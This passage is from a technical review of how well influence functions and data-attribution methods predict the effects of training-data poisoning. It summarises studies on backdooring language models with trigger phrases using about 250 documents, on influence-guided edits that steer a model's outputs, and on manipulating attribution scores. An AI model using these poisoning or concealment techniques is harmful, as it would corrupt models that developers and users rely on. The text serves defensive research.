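- It approximates each block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. In the example these have a million entries each, and inverting the two small matrices inverts the whole block.
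- It keeps the directions that this product defines but measures the curvature along each of them afresh from training data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the damped Gauss–Newton approach to language models. None of these steps accounts for the size of the data change, because even an exact inverse of G + λI would give only a derivative at zero contamination.

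### The proximal objective

For several years researchers judged damped estimates as poor approximations to retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, instead asked which problem the damped formula solves. Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, f(θ, x) the network's output and L the loss. Their proximal Bregman objective, for reducing the weight of an example (x, y) by ε, is

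(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε·L(f(θ, x), y) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term uses the Bregman divergence D, which is the loss at the new output minus the value there of the loss's tangent at the old output. For half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two outputs. This term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data, as though the old predictions were the labels. The second term favours a higher loss on the chosen example, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values.

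At ε = 0, the first and third terms are never negative and both equal zero at θˢ, so θˢ minimises the objective even if training stopped early. The objective's Hessian there is G + λI. As ε grows from zero, the minimiser therefore initially moves at the rate (G + λI)⁻¹∇L, which is the damped influence estimate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that this is an exact derivative, but of this minimiser rather than of the retrained model. Bae and colleagues call the minimiser, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function.

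In the example with 100 numbers, the proximal objective with little damping gives −0.025, the same as the influence formula. The objective replaces the other 99 numbers with the model's prediction of 0.5, so they no longer pull t towards their average of 1.

For fully trained least squares without damping, the proximal solution and the retrained model coincide at every ε. The influence estimate still falls short for 40 copies of one point because it follows the tangent of the proximal solution, not the solution itself. The proximal objective shows which solution is being differentiated, but it doesn't make extrapolation to a large group any safer.

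### TRAK's linear model

*TRAK* (2023) takes another route, replacing the network with a linear model that has a well-understood influence formula. The method computes, for each example, the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. It treats that gradient as a list of input features in a logistic regression, which is what the network looks like if one keeps only its tangent at the trained weights. Random projection compresses the gradient to a short vector φ, often of a few thousand numbers. A training example's score for a test example is then

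φ(z_test)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p),

where Q is the sum of φφᵀ over the training data and p is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. Finally, TRAK averages its estimates over several models, up to 100 in its own tests, which reduces the noise from random seeds.

TRAK holds the features fixed at those of the trained network, but a retrained network may learn different ones. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, point out that a small change in the data can send training to a different minimum, which no linear model around the old weights can predict. They also found that the scores are numerically sensitive. In an image classifier, the features varied over 10⁵ times more in some directions than in others, and Q⁻¹ magnifies small disturbances in the directions where the features vary least. Using ordinary distance to measure data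 changes, they could not prove that the ranking of any pair of training examples would survive a small shift in the data, but they could prove it for 68.7% of pairs when they measured distance relative to the features' own spread. Under the second measure, a small move in a direction where the features vary little counts as large, so the guarantee is weakest against an attacker who places poison there. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the scores and does not show that they agree with retraining.

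### Differentiating through the training run

The last family of methods abandons the minimum altogether. Training is a long chain of computations that begins with the data weights and ends with a model, and one can differentiate the whole chain. The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom fixes the starting weights, the data order and every other source of chance, so that the output f(w) depends only on the vector w of weights on the training examples. It then works as follows:

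1. Train the model once, and compute the gradient of the quantity of interest with respect to the final state of the training process.
2. Go back one training step. Compute how much the weights on the examples in that step's batch affected the final result through that step.
3. Pass the gradient back through the step's update rule, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions.

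The sum is the exact derivative of f at 1, the vector that gives every example full weight, so the first-order prediction for weights w is f(1) + ∇f·(w − 1). For the 100 numbers, the predicted change is −0.0135, which agrees with retraining for the same number of steps.

Each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The method also requires that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training recipes violate this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and differentiating only the later steps is often enough to restore smoothness, but the scores then exclude the influence of the earliest data.

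A forward version of the same calculation shows where it can go wrong. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the sensitivity r of the parameters to one example's weight as a recursion:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (the example's gradient times the learning rate, if it is in the batch).

Hₜ is the batch's Hessian and η is the learning rate. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier examples where the curvature is positive and the learning rate modest, and enlarges it where the curvature is negative. The enlargement compounds over thousands of steps.

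### How researchers test the estimates

The usual test today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, and trains a model on each. For each test example, the tester computes the Spearman rank correlation between the retrained models' actual losses and the losses that the influence scores predict. The LDS is the average of these correlations over test examples. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

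The LDS has three limitations for studying poisoning. It measures how well a method ranks the subsets, not how well it predicts the sizes of the effects. Noise also limits the score. If the retrained losses vary as much by chance as they do between subsets, even a perfect prediction of each subset's average loss has a correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Most importantly, the subsets are random, unlike the coherent groups whose members masked one another in least squares.

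### Tests that remove one example

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the first broad tests on networks. On the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers, they could compute the exact Hessian of a small network. They trained it to convergence, then removed one training example at a time and continued training from the converged solution. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retraining effects. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it. On ImageNet, a data set of over a million photographs, even the measured effects of removing one example were noisy.

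These tests changed less than 1% of the Iris data at a time, and a far smaller share of the larger datasets, so large contamination can't explain the poor results. In the same year, Basu and two other co-authors proposed a second-order correction for groups of training points. Heo and colleagues note that Basu's team itself reported worse results with the correction on non-linear models.

Bae and colleagues then split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts. The first three come from retraining from the original starting point instead of continuing from the trained weights, from damping, and from stopping early. The last two are the errors in the linear approximation and in inverting the matrix. They repeated training 20 times, each time without one randomly chosen example, and measured how far each part moved the network's outputs. The first three parts dominated in every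 network they tested, including image classifiers and a small language model. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller.

The next table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates of the change in test loss and three versions of the ground truth, using a tenth of the MNIST digits. Each removal takes out one of the 6,000 images.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Continued from the trained weights | Proximal objective |
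|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, two unrelated lists often have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so the first column shows no detectable relation to retraining. The last column shows a strong relation to the proximal objective in most of the networks. LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52, but its Pearson correlation was 0.93, which suggests that the estimates got the large effects right and ranked the small ones in the wrong order.

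This account doesn't fully explain the Iris result. Basu and colleagues trained to convergence and continued from the trained weights, which removes the first and third parts of the gap, but their estimates still failed without weight decay. They attributed the failure to the linear approximation, while Bae and colleagues usually found the error from that approximation to be small. The two groups used different networks, and damping on a singular Hessian could explain some of the difference in their results.

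Bae and colleagues also varied the number of examples removed from a multilayer perceptron's training set. The error of the linear approximation and the gap between the two ways of retraining both rose sharply as they removed more examples. So the estimate gets worse as the data change grows, even when judged only by the proximal objective.

### Tests on random subsets

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) and on two fine-tuned language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. With a random 1% of the data left out, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects accurately, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were off by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled for plotting.

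The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average behaviour of many runs and the test measured one run with a fixed seed. Still, the results strongly suggest that most of the failure at 1% came from computing the wrong derivative rather than from using a derivative at all.

The derivative itself predicts less well as more of the data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20%, and MAGIC's score fell as the fraction grew, though it stayed well above those of the other methods. They attribute the decline to curvature in the data weights, which also causes the errors in the maxbias calculation. Removing a random 20% takes out 10,000 images but leaves the mix of the data roughly unchanged. There appears to be no published test of MAGIC on a coherent group of that size.

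Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat training as drawing a model from a probability distribution that depends on the data, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One can measure this change by the shift in the mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability mass has to move and how far. In a small regression task, removing the example that changed the distribution most barely moved the mean prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A poisoning attack could therefore leave the average model unchanged and still make a bad model more likely.

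They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the ordinary influence formula is the limit of differentiation through training as training time grows, without needing a convex loss. The formula is therefore better justified for networks than its derivation suggests, but the limit is still first-order. The experiments are small, with single removed examples and one fixed subset of a data set on concrete strength. They also appear not to test large contamination fractions.

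### Tests on groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues (May 2026) tested influence estimates on groups of training examples chosen to be difficult. Each group consisted of a random training example and its nearest neighbours, judged by the network's outputs, with 400 members in total, or 100 for the concrete data set. For each of six combinations of data set and model, they built 50 groups, retrained from scratch without each one, and compared the change in average test loss with the estimates. The groups make up less than 1% of the image data but roughly a tenth of the concrete data, which has about a thousand rows.

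The plain sum of influence scores ranked the groups well for MNIST, but its correlation was near zero on the harder combinations. TRAK did about as well. The interaction term, which corrects for the curvature of the test loss, raised the rank correlation by as much as 0.67. The earlier second-order correction for groups was unstable, probably because a network's retrained weights need not change smoothly with the data weights, while the test loss does change smoothly with the model's weights.

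Their data-selection experiment changes the data much more than any removal test. From about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples, they chose the 5% with the best scores for a given task and fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on those alone. Choosing by the plain influence score gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, against 63.0 for a random 5%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the plain score gave 19.4 and random choice 46.8. Adding the interaction term raised the average to 66.9. On small networks, they found that the plain score did badly because it picked examples that each looked useful alone but came from only a few classes. The experiment measures the quality of the chosen set, not the accuracy of predicted losses, but it shows that adding up first-order scores can work badly when the data change is large.

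### Dependence on the training recipe

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied less compute-intensive methods that follow the training run, and identified learning rate and run length as the two factors behind their remaining algorithmic error. It did not cover MAGIC. In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that run length matters for MAGIC too. They trained language models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then removed random sets of 1% of the text blocks and retrained.

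For the 86-million model, they first differentiated the whole run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards. Compounded over the run, that is a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, beyond the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can hold, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size at each step gave finite scores, but those scores hardly predicted retraining. Short stretches of training, which started from a saved checkpoint, did much better:

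| Steps differentiated (86M model) | Blocks per step | LDS, 1% of blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 30,518, with clipping | 64 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The number of steps and the batch size mostly changed together, so the table can't separate their effects. Damping in the optimizer also mattered. Without it the scores overflowed, at 10⁻⁶ they reached 0.96, and at 10⁻⁴ the model never learned arithmetic. On the larger model, four stretches of 100 steps gave median scores of 0.99, 0.86, 0.99 and 0.99. The 0.86 came from the stretch in which the model began to solve arithmetic problems, the change an analyst would most want to explain.

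These scores apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks under a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns by type of text did carry over; for instance, worked solutions and isolated arithmetic facts were always over-represented among the blocks with the most extreme scores.

Lee and colleagues also deleted whole types of text, 3,200 of 25,600 blocks (12.5%), and trained for eight passes over the rest. Without worked solutions, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Worked solutions had been about equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and each type's average score was close to zero and changed sign between stretches. Adding up the scores would therefore not have predicted that this deletion would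 wipe out the skill. The share of extreme scores correctly ordered four types of text by how much deleting them hurt performance, though a random ordering would do so one time in 24. They acknowledge that a deletion this large lies far outside the range where the linear approximation applies.

### A local question, and who needs more than that

*If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, questions what use influence estimates are if they can't predict the effect of removing an example. It accepts them as a way to form hypotheses about the data but sees no strong evidence that they reliably predict the effects of changing it.

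Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates accurately answer a different question, which is how the trained model would change if one pushed it slightly to do worse on one example while holding its other predictions steady. They argue that this is often the better question. In the example with 100 numbers, continuing to train without the 3 changes t by +0.48, and the effect of training for longer hides the influence of the 3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal objective as a way to define influence without unrealistic assumptions. The local question has also been useful at least once. Influence scores suggested that language models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A", and later experiments confirmed it, according to an update to the forum post.

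The reply works for someone who wants to understand a model as it stands or adjust it with a little further training, but not for someone who will delete data and retrain. A reader raises this point in a question under *Influence functions why what and how*, and the answer there is that the proximal objective does miss data that triggered an abrupt change early in training. A model that has learned something and then unlearned it may differ from one that never learned it. The worked solutions in the arithmetic experiment are probably an example. Once a model has the skill, training it slightly against any one of them will barely affect the skill, but without them the skill never appears.

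How well influence estimates predict the results of retraining depends on the method and the size of the change. For single examples in networks, damped estimates had no detectable relation to retraining from scratch. For random 1% removals, MAGIC predicts well if the run is short or smooth enough and the retraining keeps the same seed and recipe. Its accuracy declines for larger random removals, though a comment under the forum post points to some evidence that EK-FAC scores correlate with the results of training on a random half of the data. For coherent groups, the largest removal anyone compared directly with summed scores was about a tenth of a small regression data set, and the plain sum was unreliable there.

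The person can test the method before relying on it by choosing a few dozen groups of the size and kind they expect to remove, retraining without each, and comparing the results with the scores. The number of groups matters because chance alone often gives correlations of 0.3 in either direction with 12 subsets, which Lee and colleagues used for their full run, and about half that with 48, which they used for the main short stretches. Random groups are easier to draw than groups that resemble an attack, but a good result on random groups doesn't carry over to poison that reinforces itself.

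## Influence estimates tested on poisoned neural networks

The removal tests on networks took out ordinary training data, mostly at random. Attackers design poisoned examples to work together, and only a few experiments have applied influence estimates to such data. These experiments give fairly good evidence that the scores can help find poison, but less evidence that they can predict the size of its effect. None of them bounds the worst case.

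### Finding the poison

A defender often learns of an attack from one bad output, such as a stop sign that the model reads as a speed limit. Influence scores offer a way to work back from that output to the training examples behind it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested this on ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of 50,000 photographs with 100 classes. They planted one of three attacks in the training data:

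- BadNet adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the model assigns other images with the patch to the attacker's class.
- The frequency trigger works the same way, but its pattern is too faint to see and covers the whole image.
- Witches' Brew keeps every label correct and adds faint patterns that lead the model to misclassify one chosen test image.

The poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% of CIFAR-100 (0.7% for BadNet). Starting from a single misclassified test image, Li and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for every training image, removed all images above a threshold and retrained. They counted a defence as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. EK-FAC scores succeeded in three of the six combinations of attack and data set, as did a method that clusters the network's internal activations without using influence scores.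 TRAK did worse than both.

The table shows how much of the poison the EK-FAC scores caught and their precision, the share of removed images that were poison. The last two columns give the same figures for the improved method, Δ-Influence.

| Attack and data set | EK-FAC: poison caught | EK-FAC: precision | Δ-Influence: poison caught | Δ-Influence: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
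| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the raw scores identified all 500 poisoned images, but with a precision of only 2.9%, so a defender would also discard nearly 17,000 clean images, a third of the training set. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the precision was 0.8%, slightly worse than picking images at random, since 1% of them were poisoned.

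Δ-Influence uses the same EK-FAC scores but measures how they change when the defender blurs, rotates or recolours the test image and pairs it with a random label. If a positive score means that a training image supports the model's output, the poisoned images' scores fall with each alteration, because these images taught the model to link the trigger with the attacker's class and the altered pair breaks that link. The scores of clean images mostly change little or in no consistent direction. One alteration separates the two groups poorly, so the method uses many and flags a training image only if its score drops sharply under nearly all of them.

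The full method succeeded in all six combinations, with almost no loss of accuracy after retraining. Changing only the label caught about as much poison, but with two to twelve times lower precision. Changing only the image caught less poison in every case. Requiring agreement across alterations probably explains much of the full method's precision. A clean image can score high for reasons unrelated to the trigger, such as an unusually large gradient, but its score is unlikely to drop under every alteration.

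The share of poison detected does not reliably predict whether removing it will stop the attack. Li and colleagues found that the frequency trigger kept working unless nearly all of its poisoned images were removed. This would be expected if the poisoned images are redundant, like the ten duplicates in least squares, where deleting five lowers the prediction only from 0.91 to 0.83. By contrast, removing the 19% of the Witches' Brew poison that Δ-Influence detected on CIFAR-10 stopped the attack, while removing the other 81% left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the images cause nearly all the damage. The two removals are not fully comparable, however, because the first also took out roughly 2,800 clean images that the method had flagged by mistake, while the second took out only poison. Removing only the 97 detected poisoned images would have shown whether their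 removal alone was enough to stop the attack.

The third data set, Imagenette, has larger photographs, and 10% of its training images were poisoned. EK-FAC undid all three attacks, but its removals lowered accuracy. For BadNet, the retrained model reached 68.7% accuracy, against 79.7% with Δ-Influence. When the defender knew of ten misclassified images and removed only the training images that EK-FAC flagged consistently across them, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Checking for agreement across several misclassified images can therefore provide most of the benefit that Δ-Influence gets from its alterations.

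The method must start from a bad output, so a defender cannot use it to trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image, but for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 this caught only 8% of the poison and the attack still succeeded. They argue that poisoned examples are linked more weakly to one another than they are, collectively, to the output they corrupt.

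### Attributions that an adversary can alter

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker had not tried to manipulate the influence scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, show that an adversary can alter a model's influence scores as intended by making small changes to the model. Their experiments used logistic regression on ResNet features and on standard tabular data from fairness research. A company that paid its data suppliers according to influence, for instance, could save money by lowering their scores.

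With a squared loss, a small change in the model can reverse the influence scores for a test point, because every score contains that point's residual as a factor. Suppose the residual is 0.05, and the test point has the value 1 in a feature whose typical size in the training data is 0.1. Lowering that feature's coefficient by 0.1 changes a typical training prediction by 0.01 and raises the average training loss by 0.00005, which is too little to notice. But the test residual becomes −0.05, and nearly every training example that seemed to help this prediction now seems to hurt it.

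The adversary in Yadav and colleagues' experiments changes the model directly, whereas a data poisoner controls only training examples. A poisoner would have to both corrupt a deep network through its data and disguise the source, which the experiments do not attempt. The attack is a more immediate worry for a defender who computes influence scores on a model that someone else trained.

### Predicting the effect of small edits

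Attackers can also use influence estimates. In *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the attacker slightly edits existing training examples and adds no explicit examples of the wanted behaviour. Damped EK-FAC estimates indicate which examples to edit and in which direction. The researchers then retrained the model on the edited data for a short final stretch of training and measured the behaviour. This tests the estimates' predictions, since the edits work only if the estimates give the right direction.

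Rosser and colleagues used influence estimates to edit 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images (0.2%), then repeated the last of ten passes over the data. In each of 2,000 runs, they tried to make the model assign a particular test image to a particular class. The probability of that class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The target class was the model's top choice in 10% of runs before the edits and 37% after. The starting figure was 10% because each test image was paired with all ten classes, one of which the model already preferred. Among the other 1,800 pairs, the edits changed the model's answer in 547 (30%). Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The edits did better than replacing one training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image, but usually not as well as inserting 100 such copies.

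The effect was much weaker in language models. In a small transformer trained to encode text by shifting letters along the alphabet, editing 100 of 30,000 examples (0.33%, although *Infusion* gives 0.03%) made a chosen wrong shift more probable, but the model stayed confident in the right one. Even this required changing the model's internal representation of the text, which no outside attacker could do. A more realistic test replaced actual words in the children's stories used to train a model with 8 million parameters. The goal was to make the model predict one animal in place of another. On average, the targeted animal gained more probability than the untargeted ones, but it became more probable than the correct one at only about 0.1% of positions.

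Rosser and colleagues checked the direction of the effect and how well the scores correlate with it, but they did not compare each observed size with a predicted one. Their procedure could not have revealed a uniform error in size, because scaling every estimate by the same factor leaves the chosen edits unchanged.

Small edits are also where a first-order estimate should work best. The old and new versions of a slightly edited example have nearly the same gradient and contribute nearly the same curvature. Removing the 40 copies with leverage 0.02 made the estimate five times too small, because those copies supplied most of the curvature in their direction. Making each copy's input 1% larger changes that curvature by only 1.6%, so the estimate is off by 1.6%. Changing labels in least squares doesn't change the curvature, so the estimate is exact even if every label changes.

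Rerunning only the last part of training also helps, because the model stays near the weights at which the estimate was computed. When Rosser and colleagues restarted training from earlier checkpoints, the effect generally shrank, and they say there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run or later fine-tuning. Edits they computed for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but weakly and less often.

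An attacker can try many targets and keep whatever works, so a defender has to consider all of them. A successful edit shows that at least that much damage is possible. The weak results in language models don't put an upper limit on the damage, because a better search might find more harmful edits of the same size.

### How damage to clean performance grows with the poison rate

At higher poison rates, the question is often how much worse the model becomes on everything else. For average loss on clean data, the influence scores are zero at the optimum, as noted in the discussion of untargeted poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) derive how the damage should therefore grow and compare the result with language models they trained on poisoned text.

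Let L be the clean loss, with its minimum at θ₀ and Hessian H there, and let g be the average gradient of the poisoned examples' loss at θ₀. Training minimises the clean loss with weight 1 − ε plus the poison's loss with weight ε. By the same argument that gave the influence function, the minimum moves by

δ = −εH⁻¹g + terms in ε² and higher.

Now expand the clean loss around θ₀:

L(θ₀ + δ) − L(θ₀) = ∇L(θ₀)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + …

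The gradient ∇L(θ₀) is zero, so the linear term vanishes whatever the poison is. Putting δ into the next term gives

damage ≈ (ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹g.

For the mean of data centred at 0, with loss ½t² and poison at 2, poisoning a fraction ε of the data raises the clean loss by 2ε². The loss rises by 0.0002 at 1% poison and by 0.02 at 10%, a hundredfold increase for ten times as much poison.

Halder and colleagues prove this for losses that are analytic (equal to their own power series near θ₀) and whose Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. The damage is then also a power series in ε, starting with ε² or, in special cases, a higher whole power, but never a fractional power such as ε^1.4.

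They trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters from scratch, and for each poisoned run they trained a clean one of the same length. The poison paired a trigger with gibberish or with a switch to French. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law Cεᵃ, where a depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed. Early in training, a was near 1. As training went on, it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

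Extrapolation depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose 10% poison raises perplexity by 5%. At 0.1% poison, the increase would be 0.0005% if the exponent is 2, but 0.05% if it is 1, which is a hundred times as much.

An exponent near 1 early in training isn't surprising, because the model has not yet reached the minimum of the clean loss. ∇L is therefore not zero and the linear term remains, as Halder and colleagues also derive. The poisoned run also has fewer clean tokens than a clean run with the same total number of tokens, which may lower its accuracy roughly in proportion to ε even if the model learns nothing from the poison.

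A fitted exponent between 1 and 2 does not prove that the objective is non-smooth. If the damage were exactly ε + 10ε², it would rise from 0.011 at 1% poison to 0.2 at 10%, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.26. Damage that levels off can also produce an exponent below 1 over a limited range, without any kink or jump.

Halder and colleagues find a possible cause of a non-integer exponent that persists as ε goes to zero, using a regression problem simple enough to solve. The clean data have heavy tails, with the probability of a value above u falling only as u^(−q), and the estimator clips values beyond a level τ. Clipping removes some of the clean signal, which causes an error of order τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison that gets through adds an error of order ετ. The two errors are of the same order when τ is of order ε^(−1/q), and squaring the total error gives damage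 of order ε^(2−2/q).

That calculation assumes plenty of data for each parameter. With only a few observations per parameter, poison affects a small share of the parameters, proportional to ε, but badly distorts each one. The damage is then of order ετ² from poison and τ^(−q) from clipping. Choosing τ to balance the two gives total damage of order ε^(q/(q+2)). The table compares the results for q = 2.

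| Setting | Exponent | Reduction in damage when poison falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss at its minimum | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Clipped regression, ample data | 1 | 100-fold |
| Clipped regression, few data per parameter | 0.5 | 10-fold |

The best clip level changes with ε, and the poison in this model grows with the clip level, so the poison changes with ε too. The proof for smooth losses assumes a fixed poison distribution, so it does not apply to this regression. Simulations of the regression agreed with both formulas.

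Halder and colleagues present the step from this regression to language models as a hypothesis. They suggest that limited training time acts like clipping, because the weights barely move in directions where the loss has little curvature. In one model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence of a great many such directions. The share of directions with curvature below x appeared to scale as about x^0.33, so a threshold a thousand times lower would still have about a tenth as many directions below it. Several other assumptions in the derivation have no experimental support yet.

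The derivation also treats training time differently from the measurements. It gets its special exponents, including the fall to 0, by letting training time grow as the poison rate shrinks, but the measured curves compare runs at the same point in training. For runs of equal length, the predicted damage has three terms proportional to ε and one proportional to ε², so if all four are positive, the fitted exponent must lie between 1 and 2. The rise above 1 in the larger models could therefore be a mixture of linear and quadratic damage, and the fall towards 0 in the smaller ones still lacks a good explanation.

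These results do not bound the worst case, because the experiments used two fixed kinds of poison and Halder and colleagues did not search for the text that would most damage clean performance.

### When the number of documents matters more than the fraction

For some attacks, the fraction of poisoned data hardly matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

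The results were near-constant across models but not identical. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where an increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. According to Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, 250 documents raised it by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. In all four models, the increase stayed near zero for roughly the first half of training, then rose sharply once the models had seen between 110 and 190 of the poisoned documents.

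By this measure, the first hundred poisoned documents have almost no effect and the next hundred and fifty have nearly all of it, so a derivative at zero contamination would not help predict the outcome. The lasso estimate behaves similarly, staying at zero until the poison crosses a threshold. A different measure, such as the probability of a gibberish token after the trigger, might start to rise sooner.

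In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a training batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When they fine-tuned a finished chat model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their fraction.

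Least squares shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, an attacker added m copies of an unusual input with leverage 1, and the prediction there moved to m/(1 + m). The number of clean points does not appear in that formula. If none of the clean data constrain the fit in that direction, the copies move the prediction just as far among a billion clean points as among a thousand. Where clean data do vary in that direction, their curvature grows with n, so the leverage h of each copy shrinks as 1/n and the shift mh/(1 + mh) depends on the fraction m/n. A trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text resembles the unusual input. (Regularisation can change this. A penalty whose weight grows with the amount of data, as it does when one adds it to the average loss, makes the fraction matter again.)

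On this account, the effect of poison that tries to change a model's behaviour everywhere should depend on its share of the data, because every clean example pulls the other way. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, using poison that makes a model more favourable to a person, country or religion without a trigger. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and concluded that the percentage is what matters. This evidence is weak, because the results would look the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

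The finding by Souly and colleagues complicates any guarantee stated as a fraction of the training set. For a rare trigger, the threshold breakdown point is between 100/n and 250/n, where n is the number of training documents, so it goes to zero as the training set grows. The first-order bound εγ* does not solve this problem. In a direction that only the poison constrains, the average curvature falls as 1/n, so the influence function grows in proportion to n. With m poisoned documents, ε is m/n, so the bound stays the same however much clean text the developer adds.

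The linear approximation can be inaccurate even when the contamination fraction ε is tiny, because a small amount of poison can supply nearly all the curvature of the loss in the direction it moves the model. This can happen when the poison makes up only 0.00016% of the tokens.

It is still unknown whether influence scores could find poison this rare. The lowest rate Li and colleagues tested was 0.25%, about 1,500 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In their best case, poison was about 50 times as common among the flagged images as in the whole training set. If that ratio held for a large language model, a defender would have to flag about 2% of the corpus to catch the 250 documents. A developer could tolerate losing 2% of the text, but nobody could inspect that much by hand, and the developer would have to retrain the model to learn whether the backdoor was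 gone.

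## Robust M-estimation and what it guarantees

A defender who can't find the poisoned points can still reduce the damage by training with a loss that limits each point's influence. This works well for estimating the centre of a set of numbers. Regression is harder because a poisoned point can also gain influence from its position in input space, and every known remedy for that has drawbacks.

### Huber's loss and Tukey's bisquare

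Let r be a residual divided by the scale, the typical size of the clean errors. In an M-estimate of a centre, each point pulls on the estimate with force ψ(r), called the score. The table gives the loss, the score and the weight w(r) = ψ(r)/r for positive r. For negative r, the score changes sign and the loss and weight stay the same.

| | Squared loss | Huber | Tukey's bisquare |
|---|---|---|---|
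| Loss ρ(r) | r²/2 | r²/2 up to b, then br − b²/2 | (c²/6)·(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to c, then c²/6 |
| Score ψ(r) | r | r up to b, then b | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 |
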